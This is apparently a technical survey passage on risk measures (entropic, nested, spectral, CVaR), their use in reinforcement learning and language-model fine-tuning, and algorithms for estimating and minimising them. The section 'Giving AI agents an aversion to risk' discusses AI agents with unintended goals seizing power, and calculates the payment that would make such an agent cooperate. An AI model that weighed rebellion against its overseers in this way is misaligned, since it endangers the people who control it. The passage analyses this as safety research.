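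A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it. After heads it gambles, although a fresh assessment favours the sure loss. No trader can use it as a money pump, and it never refuses free information, because one of its possible plans is to ignore what it learns. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice at length in 1990. The obvious objection is that once the coin has landed heads, the loss of 10 is impossible and should no longer affect the decision. Kupper and Schachermayer, whose theorem is described below, cite Mark Machina's point that preferences without the independence axiom lead to inconsistency unless the agent updates them suitably. A suitable update would keep the loss of 10 in the calculation, as a risk the agent has already borne.

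Whether that is reasonable for a person is another form of the old dispute about the sure-thing principle. It is less troubling for a machine, because an engineer can compute a policy in advance and have the machine follow it. It is still difficult to decide when "the start" is. An agent gambles if its accounts begin before the toss, but not if they begin after heads. A spacecraft's mission has a natural beginning, but there is no obvious one for an assistant that handles thousands of tasks over several months.

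### What time consistency leaves

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, worked out which law-invariant measures are time consistent. Their setting has infinitely many periods, each of which brings a new independent random number with a continuous distribution, and the losses are bounded. They assume that the risk of no loss is zero, and that $R_t$ is monotone and translation equivariant for amounts known at time $t$. They also assume that $R_0$ assigns a positive risk to losing any positive amount on any event of positive probability. Under these conditions, $R$ is law-invariant and time consistent if and only if

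$$R_t(X) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tau X} \,\big|\, \text{information at } t\big]$$

for some $\tau$. This is entropic risk, with expected loss as the case $\tau = 0$ and the largest possible loss as the case $\tau = \infty$. Negative values of $\tau$, which are risk-seeking, also qualify. The measure is convex when $\tau \ge 0$ and coherent only at the two extremes, so every spectral measure except expected loss is excluded.

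The proof builds losses out of small coin tosses. Suppose the agent finds a toss for plus or minus $\varepsilon$ as bad as a sure loss of $\eta$. By law invariance, every later toss is equivalent to the same sure loss, whatever happened before. Time consistency lets the agent add up these sure losses along any sequence of tosses, including one that stops when the total reaches a chosen level. With small enough tosses and a suitable stopping rule, the final total comes as close as we like to any bounded loss. The agent's attitude to small tosses therefore determines its attitude to every bounded loss, and for each $\eta$ some entropic measure gives the toss the same value.

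A second theorem does not assume translation equivariance. Under mild continuity conditions, it shows that a risk measure that rises strictly with the loss is law-invariant and time-consistent exactly when it is a certainty equivalent $\ell^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)])$ of expected utility. An agent that wants a law-invariant and time-consistent measure can therefore be cautious through the shape of its loss function $\ell$, but not by weighting outcomes by their rank.

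Kupper and Schachermayer point out that any translation-equivariant measure with both properties is additive for independent losses, so pooling them does not reduce the total measured risk.

A weaker requirement is that a position must be acceptable today if it will be acceptable tomorrow whatever happens overnight, and unacceptable today if it will be unacceptable tomorrow whatever happens. Stefan Weber showed that the law-invariant convex measures with this property are those under which a position is acceptable when its average penalty is within a limit. Expectiles are among them, because their acceptance rule compares expected gains with expected losses. CVaR does not meet even this weaker requirement. With a tolerance of 6 at level 0.8, predictor A and a sure loss of 6 are both acceptable, but a coin toss between them has a CVaR of 7 and is not.

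### Nested measures

One remedy is to give up law invariance and use a nested measure, which scores the last step first and treats that score as a loss in the step before. In the coin example, the gamble scores 4.5, so the toss scores 8.625 with the gamble and 8.5 with the sure loss. The agent prefers the sure loss both before and after the toss, and is time consistent by construction.

The drawback is that the score now depends on when uncertainty is resolved. If a single draw decided between losses of 0, 6 and 10 with the same overall probabilities, the nested score would be 8.25, not 8.625. Caution also accumulates over time. Suppose an agent loses 1 with probability one half at each of ten independent steps. Each step scores 0.75, so the nested total is 7.5. Applying $R$ once to the total loss gives 5.6. Over a thousand steps the figures are 750 and 506, although the total loss will almost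 certainly be close to 500.

The representation by reweighted probabilities explains the gap. $R$ can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.5. The nested version can do so again at every step, so over ten steps it can multiply a probability by up to $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. An engineer who fears that conditions may turn bad again at each step may want this protection, but it is excessive for someone who only dislikes a large total loss.

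### Static measures with an enlarged state

The other remedy is to apply $R$ once to the total loss, which makes it a static measure, and to keep to the resulting plan. Bäuerle and Glauner show how to compute such a plan for any spectral measure with a bounded spectrum. They use the formula that writes the measure as the mean of a convex function $g$ of the loss plus a constant, minimised over $g$. If $C^\pi$ is the total loss under policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, then

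$$\min_\pi R_w(C^\pi) = \min_g \Big\{ \min_\pi \mathbb{E}[g(C^\pi)] + \int_0^1 g^*(w(q))\,dq \Big\}.$$

For a fixed $g$, the inner problem is an ordinary expected-utility problem, so the agent can solve it step by step if its description of the current state includes the loss so far. If later losses are discounted, the description must also include the current discount factor.

In the coin example, one suitable function is

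$$g(x) = \tfrac12 x + 3 + \max(x - 6,\, 0).$$

It gives 8.25 for the plan to gamble and 8.5 for the sure loss. After heads, the sure loss has $g(4) = 5$ and the gamble has a mean of $(3 + 6)/2 = 4.5$, so the agent still wants to gamble. The agent resolutely follows its rank-weighted plan, but from the first step onwards it behaves like someone with a fixed curve.

| Method | Before the toss: sure loss | Before the toss: gamble | After heads: sure loss | After heads: gamble |
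|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 7.00 | 6.50 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| $R$, assessed afresh | 8.50 | 8.25 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| $R$, nested | 8.50 | 8.63 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| $R$, static with $g$ fixed | 8.50 | 8.25 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Entropic risk, $\tau = 0.5$ | 8.71 | 8.75 | 4.00 | 4.71 |

The difficult part is finding $g$. For CVaR this means finding one threshold, but for a general spectrum the space of possible functions is infinite-dimensional. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that a best function exists and approximate it by solving a finite-dimensional problem, with an error bound set in advance. They apply the method to an insurer that buys reinsurance each year to reduce its capital costs. If the reinsurer's premium depends only on the expected claim, the best contracts are stop-loss contracts, under which the reinsurer pays the part of the claims above a threshold.

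### Reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning systems use neither remedy. They estimate the distribution of future losses for each action and pick the action with the lowest risk, starting afresh at every step. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, explain that this method generally optimises neither the static nor the nested measure, and can be too optimistic or too conservative.

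They optimise the static measure instead, with an actor-critic method. One part of the system, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, evaluates them by learning the quantiles of the total result. The actor improves its policy for the current $g$, and the system then recalculates $g$ from the learned quantiles. They give versions for agents that learn by acting and for agents that learn only from recorded data, a setting in which they knew of no earlier work on static measures. They prove convergence when the numbers of states and actions are finite, and report that their algorithms consistently outperform existing risk-sensitive methods. The agent is cautious because the measure weights outcomes by their rank. They prefer general spectra to CVaR because CVaR ignores how well the agent does when things go well.

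Moghimi and Ku say that such an agent becomes more cautious after good luck, to protect its overall result, but this is true only in some cases. With a mixture of the mean and one CVaR, $g$ is straight except for a bend at the threshold, so the agent is cautious only when the next losses could move its total across the bend. In the coin example, heads leaves the total at 6 or less whatever the agent does, so good luck makes the agent bolder than a fresh assessment would.

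### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher, while staying close to the original model. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a second model to score harm. Safe RLHF limits the expected harm, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

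Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the mean by a comparison of whole distributions. Ideally, every quantile of the new model's harm would be at most the same quantile for a reference model, which would guarantee an improvement under every spectral measure. Because this is hard to enforce, they require only that

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(q) - F_{\text{new}}^{-1}(q),\; 0\big)\,dq$$

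reach a chosen value. They note that the integral does not itself certify an improvement at every quantile, and the running example shows how far apart the two can be. If B is the reference and A the new model, the integral is 1.0, because A is better at eight of the ten ranks. Its worst loss of 10 counts for nothing, since the formula ignores deteriorations. Weighting the ranks as CVaR at level 0.8 does still leaves a positive value of 0.5, while the CVaR itself doubles from 3 to 6.

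The guarantee for spectral measures therefore holds only when no quantile gets worse, which a developer would have to check separately. Chittepu and colleagues ran tests on BeaverTails, a set of questions about harmful topics, and on HarmBench, which the training did not cover. They found that responses were less harmful than with Safe RLHF and comparably helpful. The risk aversion again comes from weighting outcomes by rank, here through the weights on the quantiles.

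Earlier work fine-tuned language models to minimise CVaR at a fixed level. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no single level is likely to suit every use. A medical assistant needs to avoid even rare harmful answers, but the same strictness could make a creative writing assistant dull. They trained one model that takes the level as an input, so users can set it themselves. A small network turns the level into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. A second network predicts the threshold $c$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each prompt and level.

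They trained a model with 70 million parameters at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. The table gives the CVaR of the model's harm scores, where lower is better and negative values are possible.

| Test level | Original model | Told the level in the prompt, no training | Trained only at 0.1 | Trained only at 0.9 | Separate model for each test level | One conditioned model |
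|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.83 | −0.98 | −5.57 | −8.48 | −8.58 | −8.54 |
| 0.6 | 2.66 | −1.17 | −6.62 | −8.68 | −8.73 | −8.71 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | −1.46 | −7.55 | −9.06 | −9.10 | −9.08 |
| 0.2 | 2.38 | −1.63 | −8.74 | −9.14 | −9.21 | −9.19 |

The conditioned model nearly matches models trained separately for each level, with about 1 percent more parameters and 8 percent more training time than a single fixed-level model. The model trained only at 0.9 also nearly matches them, falling short by at most 0.1, which is less than the spread of about 0.2 between training runs. On this task, a developer could therefore simply have chosen a strict level. The harm score does not measure how much strictness reduces helpfulness, so the table does not show which level is best.

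The choice seems to matter more for a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. In the worst fifth of continuations, a model trained at level 0.1 had an average probability of 0.71 of sounding negative, compared with 0.32 for a model trained at 0.8. When the mismatch was reversed, a model trained at 0.9 and tested at 0.2 averaged 0.21, compared with 0.09 for one trained at 0.2. These gaps are less certain because results varied by about 0.25 between runs. With conditioning, developers don't have to train a model for every level, but someone still has to decide how cautious the model should be for each use.

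Liu and colleagues also calculate CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. This nested measure, with the mean on the outside, guards against unlucky responses but not against prompts that the model always handles badly. If A's ten losses came from ten prompts, each always answered the same way, the objective would be 2.0 at every level. Chittepu and colleagues instead pool the harm scores of all prompts, which would give A a CVaR of 6 at level 0.8.

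Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, apply the mixture of the mean and CVaR to image generators without changing the generators' parameters. For a fixed threshold, they can steer the generator with existing methods and a modified loss, as in Bäuerle and Glauner's inner problem. They then search for the best threshold. The objective is convex in the threshold for any fixed way of steering, but it can have several local minima once the steering adapts to the threshold. They therefore add a quadratic term that makes it convex. In their experiments with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method improved the worst results while keeping the average competitive.

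### Giving AI agents an aversion to risk

Developers use these training methods to avoid bad outputs. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI agents averse to risk in their own resources, as protection in case they have goals their developers did not intend. An agent with unintended goals might try to seize power if it thought it had a good enough chance of succeeding. If it values small amounts of money almost as much as vast ones, people could pay it to cooperate instead.

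The proposed utility of wealth $x$ is $1 - e^{-ax}$. Maximising its expectation is equivalent to minimising the entropic risk of the loss $-x$ with $\tau = a$, so the risk aversion comes entirely from the curvature of the utility function. Suppose an agent believes that a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.5, and that people would keep a promise to pay it with probability 0.51. With $a = 0.01$ per dollar, an offer of about 394 dollars is enough for the agent to prefer the deal to rebelling. That is roughly 10 cents a day if the agent discounts future payments at 10 percent a year. With $a$ ten thousand times smaller, the offer has to be about 3.94 million dollars.

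Rank weighting would not work here. A risk-neutral agent would need an offer of $0.5/0.51$, or 98 percent, of everything it could seize. An agent with linear utility and the risk function $r(p) = p^2$ would need $0.5^2/0.51^2$, which is still 96 percent. Rank weighting changes the weights of the outcomes but not their sizes, so a large enough prize still outweighs any fixed offer. Exponential utility has an upper limit, so the agent with $a = 0.01$ prefers a sure 70 dollars to an even chance of any sum, however large. Rabin considered such extreme caution absurd in people, but this proposal aims to produce it in the agent.

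Forethought also prefers this curve to rank-dependent utility because agents that have it satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and are immune to the usual money pumps, so they have less reason to argue themselves out of their caution. This reason alone is not decisive, since sophisticated or resolute agents with rank-dependent utility can avoid the pumps too. The curve also makes an agent's choices independent of its existing wealth and of independent risks it already faces, so a trainer can tell which choice to reward without knowing what the agent thinks it owns.

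The agent's risk aversion must stay within limits. An agent that is too averse would rather steal 10 dollars with near certainty than accept a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars. Small payments also fail if the agent thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive. The proposal therefore offers little protection against a system that is nearly certain of winning.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to train this attitude into four language models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They gave a copy of each model a description of a risk-averse character, then trained the original to respond as the copy did in 960 open-ended situations, such as allocating a research budget. The test problems instead stated explicit odds. In one, an agent with $70,000 chooses between a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000 and an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000, and loses everything if the gamble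 fails. An agent with the intended attitude takes the second option, giving up about $665,000 in expected value to cut the chance of ruin from 22 to 14 percent.

On test problems in the standard format, the trained models did about as well as models trained directly on that format. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for instance by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", the best versions of two Qwen models made the target choice in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the standard format. For two Gemma models, however, training on the standard format worked at least as well, and the largest Gemma model became too cautious on every problem designed to test its degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards. The caution carried over weakly to decisions about another user's money,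 which is undesirable if that user is risk-neutral.

### The attitudes that models already have

Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* examines which attitudes to risk should guide AI agents that act for people. It describes most people as at least moderately risk-averse, and warns that reckless agents could cause harm for which nobody is accountable. An agent that minimises expected loss may therefore not act as its user would.

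Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models treat risk differently depending on whom they are choosing for. They offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. GPT-5.6 valued the gamble at 9.5 tokens whether it was choosing for itself, for a person or for another AI. Claude Opus 5 valued it at 9.1 for itself, 8.0 for a person and 9.5 for another AI. Kimi K3 valued it at 9.6 for itself, 7.8 for a person and 9.2 for another AI. Attaching a consequence to the tokens, such as money for the person or extra computing power for an AI, usually made models more cautious.

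Opus 5's valuation also varied more over repeated trials, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, while three other leading models stayed below 0.04. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the more stable model, which contradicts their own figures. They suggest that the other models are steady because they calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is asked.

Even some of these models departed from risk neutrality when the stakes were larger. In gambles with equal chances of paying 0.5 or 1.5 times a given sum, GPT-5.6 was neutral at 10 dollars but gave up about 8 percent of the expected value at 10 million. The figure rose from about 5 to 15 percent for Opus 5 and from 10 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. A test with small sums is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle large ones.

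Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate curvature from rank, but their figures rule out the simplest version of each. A fixed spectrum applied to money is positively homogeneous, so it would give up the same percentage at every stake. An exponential curve that gives up 5 percent at 10 dollars would give up about 48 percent at 1,000. The percentage Opus 5 gives up rises gradually with the stake, which fits neither. Since every gamble had even odds, the tests also cannot show how the models weight rare disasters. Offering a model the coin example would help to separate the two explanations. If it plans to gamble before the toss but takes the sure loss after heads, no fixed curve over final losses can explain both choices.

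## Estimating and minimising the measures from data

So far we have treated the ten losses of A and B as the whole distribution. In practice they would be a sample, and a learner would have to estimate the risk measure from such samples while changing the model. This is harder than with the mean, because the weight of each loss depends on all the other losses.

### The sorted sum and its subgradient

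Let $\ell_{(1)}(\theta) \le \dots \le \ell_{(n)}(\theta)$ be the losses of a model with parameters $\theta$ on $n$ training cases, in increasing order. The empirical spectral risk is the weighted sum

$$\hat R_w(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, \ell_{(i)}(\theta),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that the spectrum gives to rank $i$.

If no two losses are equal, a small enough change in $\theta$ leaves their order unchanged, so each case keeps its weight and the gradient is $\sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_{(i)}(\theta)$. To compute it, one evaluates all $n$ losses, sorts them and differentiates the weighted sum.

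When losses tie, several orderings sort them, and each gives a different vector. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) shows that for convex losses, these vectors and all their weighted averages are the subgradients of $\hat R_w$, meaning the slopes of the planes that touch its graph from below. A point is a minimum if zero is a subgradient there.

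Ties have probability zero at a typical $\theta$, but the minimum often lies exactly on one, because training lowers the largest loss until another loss catches up with it. Suppose a model has one parameter and two training cases, with losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. The spectrum $2q$ gives the smaller loss a weight of 1/4 and the larger a weight of 3/4, so

$$\hat R_w(\theta) = \theta^2 + |\theta| + 1.$$

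The minimum is at $\theta = 0$, where both losses are 1. The two orderings give slopes of 1 and −1 there. A slope of zero lies between them, but sorting the losses never produces it. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.1 ends up jumping between about 0.056 and −0.056. Shrinking the steps fixes this but slows convergence.

If the losses are not convex in $\theta$, as with neural networks, a zero subgradient may mark a local minimum or a saddle point. Le (2026), in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, proves that for smooth models the stationary points for a sample still resemble those for the population. The proof treats a spectral risk as a problem of matching a distribution of weights to the distribution of losses. If the loss is continuously differentiable in $\theta$ and satisfies a moment condition, then for any $\varepsilon$ and a large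 enough sample, every empirical subgradient at $\theta$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a population subgradient at some point within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta$.

The theorem does not cover networks with ReLU units, whose outputs have kinks. Le gives toy examples of matching problems where both the cost and the model have kinks. In these examples, the sample objective keeps developing a local minimum that the population objective lacks.

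### Why small batches mislead

Sorting all $n$ losses at every step takes a lot of computation. Ordinary training saves time by using a small random batch of cases, whose average gradient is correct in expectation, but the batch gradient of a spectral measure is biased. The table shows the expected CVaR at level 0.8 of a batch drawn without replacement from the ten cases.

| Cases in the batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
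|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 2.00 | 3.24 | 4.23 | 5.98 | 6.00 |
| Predictor B | 2.30 | 2.53 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

The CVaR of a single case is its loss, so a learner that uses batches of one minimises expected loss and chooses A. In a batch of two, the worst fifth comes entirely from the case with the larger loss, so the CVaR estimate is that loss, and the learner minimises its expected value.

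The estimate is never too high on average, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula shows why. For a fixed threshold $c$, the cost in that formula is $c$ plus $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the average excess over $c$. This is an ordinary average, so its expected value over batches equals its value on the full data. Let $c^*$ be the best threshold for the full data. The CVaR of a batch is the minimum over $c$ for that batch, so it is at most the value at $c^*$. Taking expectations on both sides gives

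$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{batch})] \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{full data}).$$

For A at level 0.8, $c^* = 2$. At this threshold, a batch consisting only of the loss of 10 gives $2 + 5 \times 8 = 42$, and any other single case gives 2, so the average is 6. When each batch uses its own best threshold, the 42 falls to 10 and the average falls to 2. The same inequality holds for every mixture of CVaRs, and therefore for every spectral measure. It also holds when the batch is a whole test set drawn from a population, so a model's CVaR on a test set tends to be lower than its CVaR on the population.

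*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) bounds the bias of batch CVaR. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, the bias for batches of $m$ independent cases is at most a constant times $B/\sqrt{(1-\alpha)m}$. If the quantile function has no jumps or steep rises, the bias shrinks like $1/m$. The paper also shows that the expected batch CVaR is a weighted average of quantiles, with weights that rise gradually instead of in a step as CVaR's do. Training on small batches therefore minimises a spectral measure that is less averse to risk than intended.

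Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. In experiments with linear classifiers on images, Levy and colleagues found it negligible with batches of only 10 cases, and their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use all the data at every step. Mehta and colleagues report that training with batches of 64 failed to converge on 20,000 wildlife photographs, which they attribute to bias and variance. Part of the disagreement is probably about precision. Comparisons like Mehta's measure how closely an algorithm approaches the exact minimum of the training objective, and a bias too small to affect predictions can still keep it from reaching that minimum.

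Levy and colleagues also describe a way to remove most of the bias with little extra computation. At each step the learner computes the gradient on a small batch, then picks a larger batch size at random, with each doubling half as likely as the one before. It subtracts the average of the gradients on the larger batch's two halves from the gradient on the whole batch, divides the difference by the probability of having picked that size, and adds the result to the small-batch gradient as a correction. On average this gives the same gradient as the largest allowed batch, but the average number of cases per step grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size. In practice the corrections made the gradients so noisy that ordinary batches of a well-chosen size worked better.

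### Algorithms for CVaR

The bias disappears if the learner keeps one threshold $c$ for all batches and adjusts it gradually, because the objective is then an average over cases. At each step of this joint descent, with step size $h$, the learner draws a case and compares its loss with $c$.

- If the loss is below $c$, the model stays as it is and $c$ falls by $h$.
- If the loss is above $c$, the model takes a gradient step of size $h/(1-\alpha)$ and $c$ rises by $h\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

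At level 0.8, the threshold rises by $4h$ when a loss exceeds it and falls by $h$ otherwise, so it settles where one loss in five exceeds it. For convex losses, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest CVaR after a number of steps proportional to $1/((1-\alpha)^2\varepsilon^2)$, regardless of the size of the training set.

Training is difficult because most cases contribute nothing to the model and the rest contribute a great deal. At level 0.99, only one case in a hundred changes the model, and its gradient is multiplied by a hundred. In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) found that these large gradients often caused numerical overflow in neural networks unless the learning rate was much lower.

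Their alternative is to draw the hard cases more often and take steps of normal size. It treats the worst-case form of CVaR as a game, in which a sampler chooses probabilities for the training cases to make the expected loss large, and a learner changes the model to make it small. Let $k = (1-\alpha)n$ be the number of cases in the tail. Every case starts with the same score, and each round has four steps:

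1. The sampler draws a set of $k$ cases, with probability proportional to the product of their scores, and then one case $i$ at random from that set.
2. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step on case $i$.
3. The sampler divides the loss on case $i$ by $q_i$, the probability of drawing that case, to make up for cases it seldom sees.
4. It multiplies the score of case $i$ by the exponential of this quotient times a small constant.

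Drawing a set first ensures that no case has a probability above $1/k$, the same limit that CVaR places on its reweightings. Computing the probabilities exactly would be too slow for large datasets, so the implementation approximates them.

Curi and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the training CVaR exceeds its minimum by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{n\log n/T}$ on average, plus the learner's own optimisation error. The losses must lie between 0 and 1, and the learner must be able to nearly minimise any weighted average of them. The second condition is not guaranteed in general for neural networks, although gradient descent often does well. Making this bound small also takes many passes over the data, whereas the bound for joint descent does not depend on $n$. When training a network, however, adaptive sampling reached 85 percent training accuracy in 7 passes, while joint descent never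 got beyond 70 percent.

### Algorithms for general spectra

A general spectrum has no single threshold to track. However, once the weight of each case is fixed, the objective is an ordinary weighted sum, for which fast methods exist. Mehta and colleagues use this in an algorithm called LSVRG. At the start of each pass it computes and sorts all the losses, gives each case $i$ the weight $\lambda_i$ for its rank, and stores the current parameters $\bar\theta$ together with the full gradient $\bar g = \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla\ell_i(\bar\theta)$. It then draws cases at random and moves against

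$$v = n\lambda_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta) - n\lambda_i \nabla \ell_i(\bar\theta) + \bar g.$$

In expectation, the first term is the gradient at $\theta$ and the other two cancel. Subtracting the old gradient of the same case removes most of the noise when $\theta$ is close to $\bar\theta$, so these methods are called variance-reduced.

The algorithm relies on the order of the losses settling near the minimum, but in the example with two cases the order keeps changing. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the weighted sum of $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$ is smallest at $\theta = -0.5$. The first loss is larger there, so the weights swap and the next minimum is at 0.5. If every pass finds its minimum, the parameter jumps between these two values forever. Mehta and colleagues observed something similar with CVaR on simulated data, where the order had not settled after 64 passes. With smoother spectra,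 the order settled and the algorithm converged quickly.

The convergence proof for LSVRG applies to a smoothed version of the spectral risk. A spectral risk is the largest weighted sum of the losses that can be obtained by rearranging the weights or averaging such rearrangements. Subtracting a penalty for unequal weights from the sum before maximising it makes the maximising weights change gradually with $\theta$. LSVRG converges to the minimum of this penalised objective, but the proof needs a penalty so large that this minimum may differ noticeably from that of the original objective.

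Ge and Jiang (2024), in *SOREL*, keep the original objective and slow down the weights instead. In round $k$ their algorithm computes

$$\lambda^{k+1} = \arg\max_\lambda \Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i \ell_i(\theta^k) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\lambda - \lambda^k\|^2\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over the same rearrangements and averages, and $\eta$ controls how far the weights may move. It then approximately minimises the weighted sum over $\theta$ by a variance-reduced method, with a similar penalty for moving far from $\theta^k$. The full algorithm also extrapolates from the last two sets of losses to speed up convergence.

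Even without these refinements, updating the weights more slowly solves the example. With starting weights of 1/4 and 3/4, $\theta = -0.5$ and $\eta = 1/8$, the new weights are 3/8 and 5/8, and the weighted sum is smallest at $\theta = -0.25$. Each further round halves the distance from $\theta$ to zero, and the weights approach 1/2 each, which sorting alone can never assign.

For convex losses and a strongly convex penalty on the parameters, such as a multiple of their squared length, Ge and Jiang prove that their algorithm's expected squared distance from the minimum falls like $1/k^2$. Up to a logarithmic factor, this is the best rate possible even for methods that use all the data at every step. They tested a simplified version that, for example, makes one pass over the data per round. On five regression datasets, it reached the minimum in every setting, but LSVRG often did not.

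Their guarantee does not cover penalties proportional to the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which people use to make many parameters exactly zero. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization*, solve the problem with these penalties using a method that draws on all the data and on information about curvature. The method introduces a separate variable for each case's prediction score and gradually forces these variables to agree with the model. Each round then reduces to a smooth problem with one unknown per case. The gradient of this problem has kinks, but it has generalised derivatives that Newton's method can use. The method handles the ranks by sorting the cases and merging neighbours whenever their updated scores would be in the wrong order.

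The loss must be convex and never decrease as the score rises, which allows the logistic and hinge losses used in classification but not squared error. Xiao and colleagues report that their method runs faster than an established alternative, with comparable accuracy.

In the table, a loss is Lipschitz if its slope in $\theta$ has a fixed bound, and smooth if that slope changes gradually.

| Method | Measure | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
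|---|---|---|---|
| Joint descent on $\theta$ and $c$ | CVaR | Convex, Lipschitz losses | Error $\varepsilon$ after about $1/((1-\alpha)^2\varepsilon^2)$ gradients |
| Batches with random corrections | CVaR | Convex, Lipschitz, bounded losses | Error $\varepsilon$ after about $1/((1-\alpha)\varepsilon^2)$ gradients |
| Adaptive sampling | CVaR | Losses in $[0,1]$, near-perfect minimisation of weighted averages | Error of order $\sqrt{n\log n/T}$ after $T$ rounds |
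| LSVRG | Smoothed spectral | Convex, Lipschitz, smooth losses, squared penalty | Expected distance halves every fixed number of steps |
| SOREL | Spectral | Convex, Lipschitz, smooth losses, strongly convex penalty | Squared distance $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ rounds |
| Newton-type | Spectral, sparse models | Loss convex and non-decreasing in the score, error-bound condition | Convergence, at a linear rate near the solution |

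Apart from adaptive sampling, all these guarantees require convex losses, so none of them covers the training of a neural network.

### From the training data to the population

The model with the smallest training risk may merely have been lucky on the training cases, so theorists bound the gap between sample and population for all candidate models at once. Curi and colleagues give a simple version for $M$ models with losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model's sample CVaR is within

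$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true CVaR. For 1,000 models, 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.03 for the mean and 0.16 at level 0.8. At level 0.99 it is 3.3, which says nothing about a loss that cannot exceed 1.

Other results cover richer classes of models and more measures. Khim and colleagues proved uniform bounds for rank-weighted measures in 2020, and Lee and colleagues did so for optimised certainty equivalents. Both assumed bounded losses and treated one measure at a time. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, bound the error in the whole loss distribution instead. Let $\hat F_f(x)$ be the share of sample cases on which model $f$ has a loss of at most $x$, and $F_f(x)$ the true probability. For $M$ models, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

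$$\sup_{f,\,x}\big|\hat F_f(x) - F_f(x)\big| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4M)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If losses lie between 0 and $B$, an error of at most $d$ in the distribution changes a spectral measure by at most $w(1)\,B\,d$, where $w(1)$ is the largest weight in the spectrum. The same sample therefore gives bounds that hold for all these measures at once, so an engineer can plot a model's whole CVaR curve, or choose a spectrum after seeing the data, without weakening the guarantee. The bound on the distribution holds for any loss, but when losses are unbounded, a small error in the distribution can still cause a large error in CVaR.

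Tao, Delage and Xu (2025) prove in *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* that, when decision rules can take almost any continuous form, the smallest sample risk converges to the smallest true risk as the sample grows.

### How much data the tail needs

Uniform bounds are pessimistic. For one fixed model, Hu (2025), in *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management*, gives an approximate confidence interval. If the loss has a finite variance and the best threshold $c$ is unique, the sample CVaR is roughly normal around the true value, with variance

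$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\max(X-c,\,0)\big)}{(1-\alpha)^2\, n}.$$

Suppose A's ten losses describe a population, and an engineer tests A on 1,000 cases. The 95 percent interval is $2.0 \pm 0.17$ for the mean and $6.0 \pm 0.74$ for CVaR at level 0.8. She would need 19 times as many cases to measure CVaR as precisely as the mean. At level 0.9 the formula fails because every threshold from 2 to 10 is equally good. The sample CVaR at that level can be below 10 but never above it.

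The next table uses the formula to give the number of cases needed for a standard error of 0.1 in two populations. In the first, the loss exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. In the second, which has a heavier tail, the loss exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$.

| Level $\alpha$ | CVaR, light tail | Cases needed | CVaR, heavy tail | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 1.00 | 100 | 1.50 | 75 |
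| 0.8 | 2.61 | 900 | 2.56 | 1,400 |
| 0.9 | 3.30 | 1,900 | 3.23 | 4,500 |
| 0.99 | 5.61 | 19,900 | 6.96 | 215,000 |
| 0.999 | 7.91 | 199,900 | 15.00 | 10 million |

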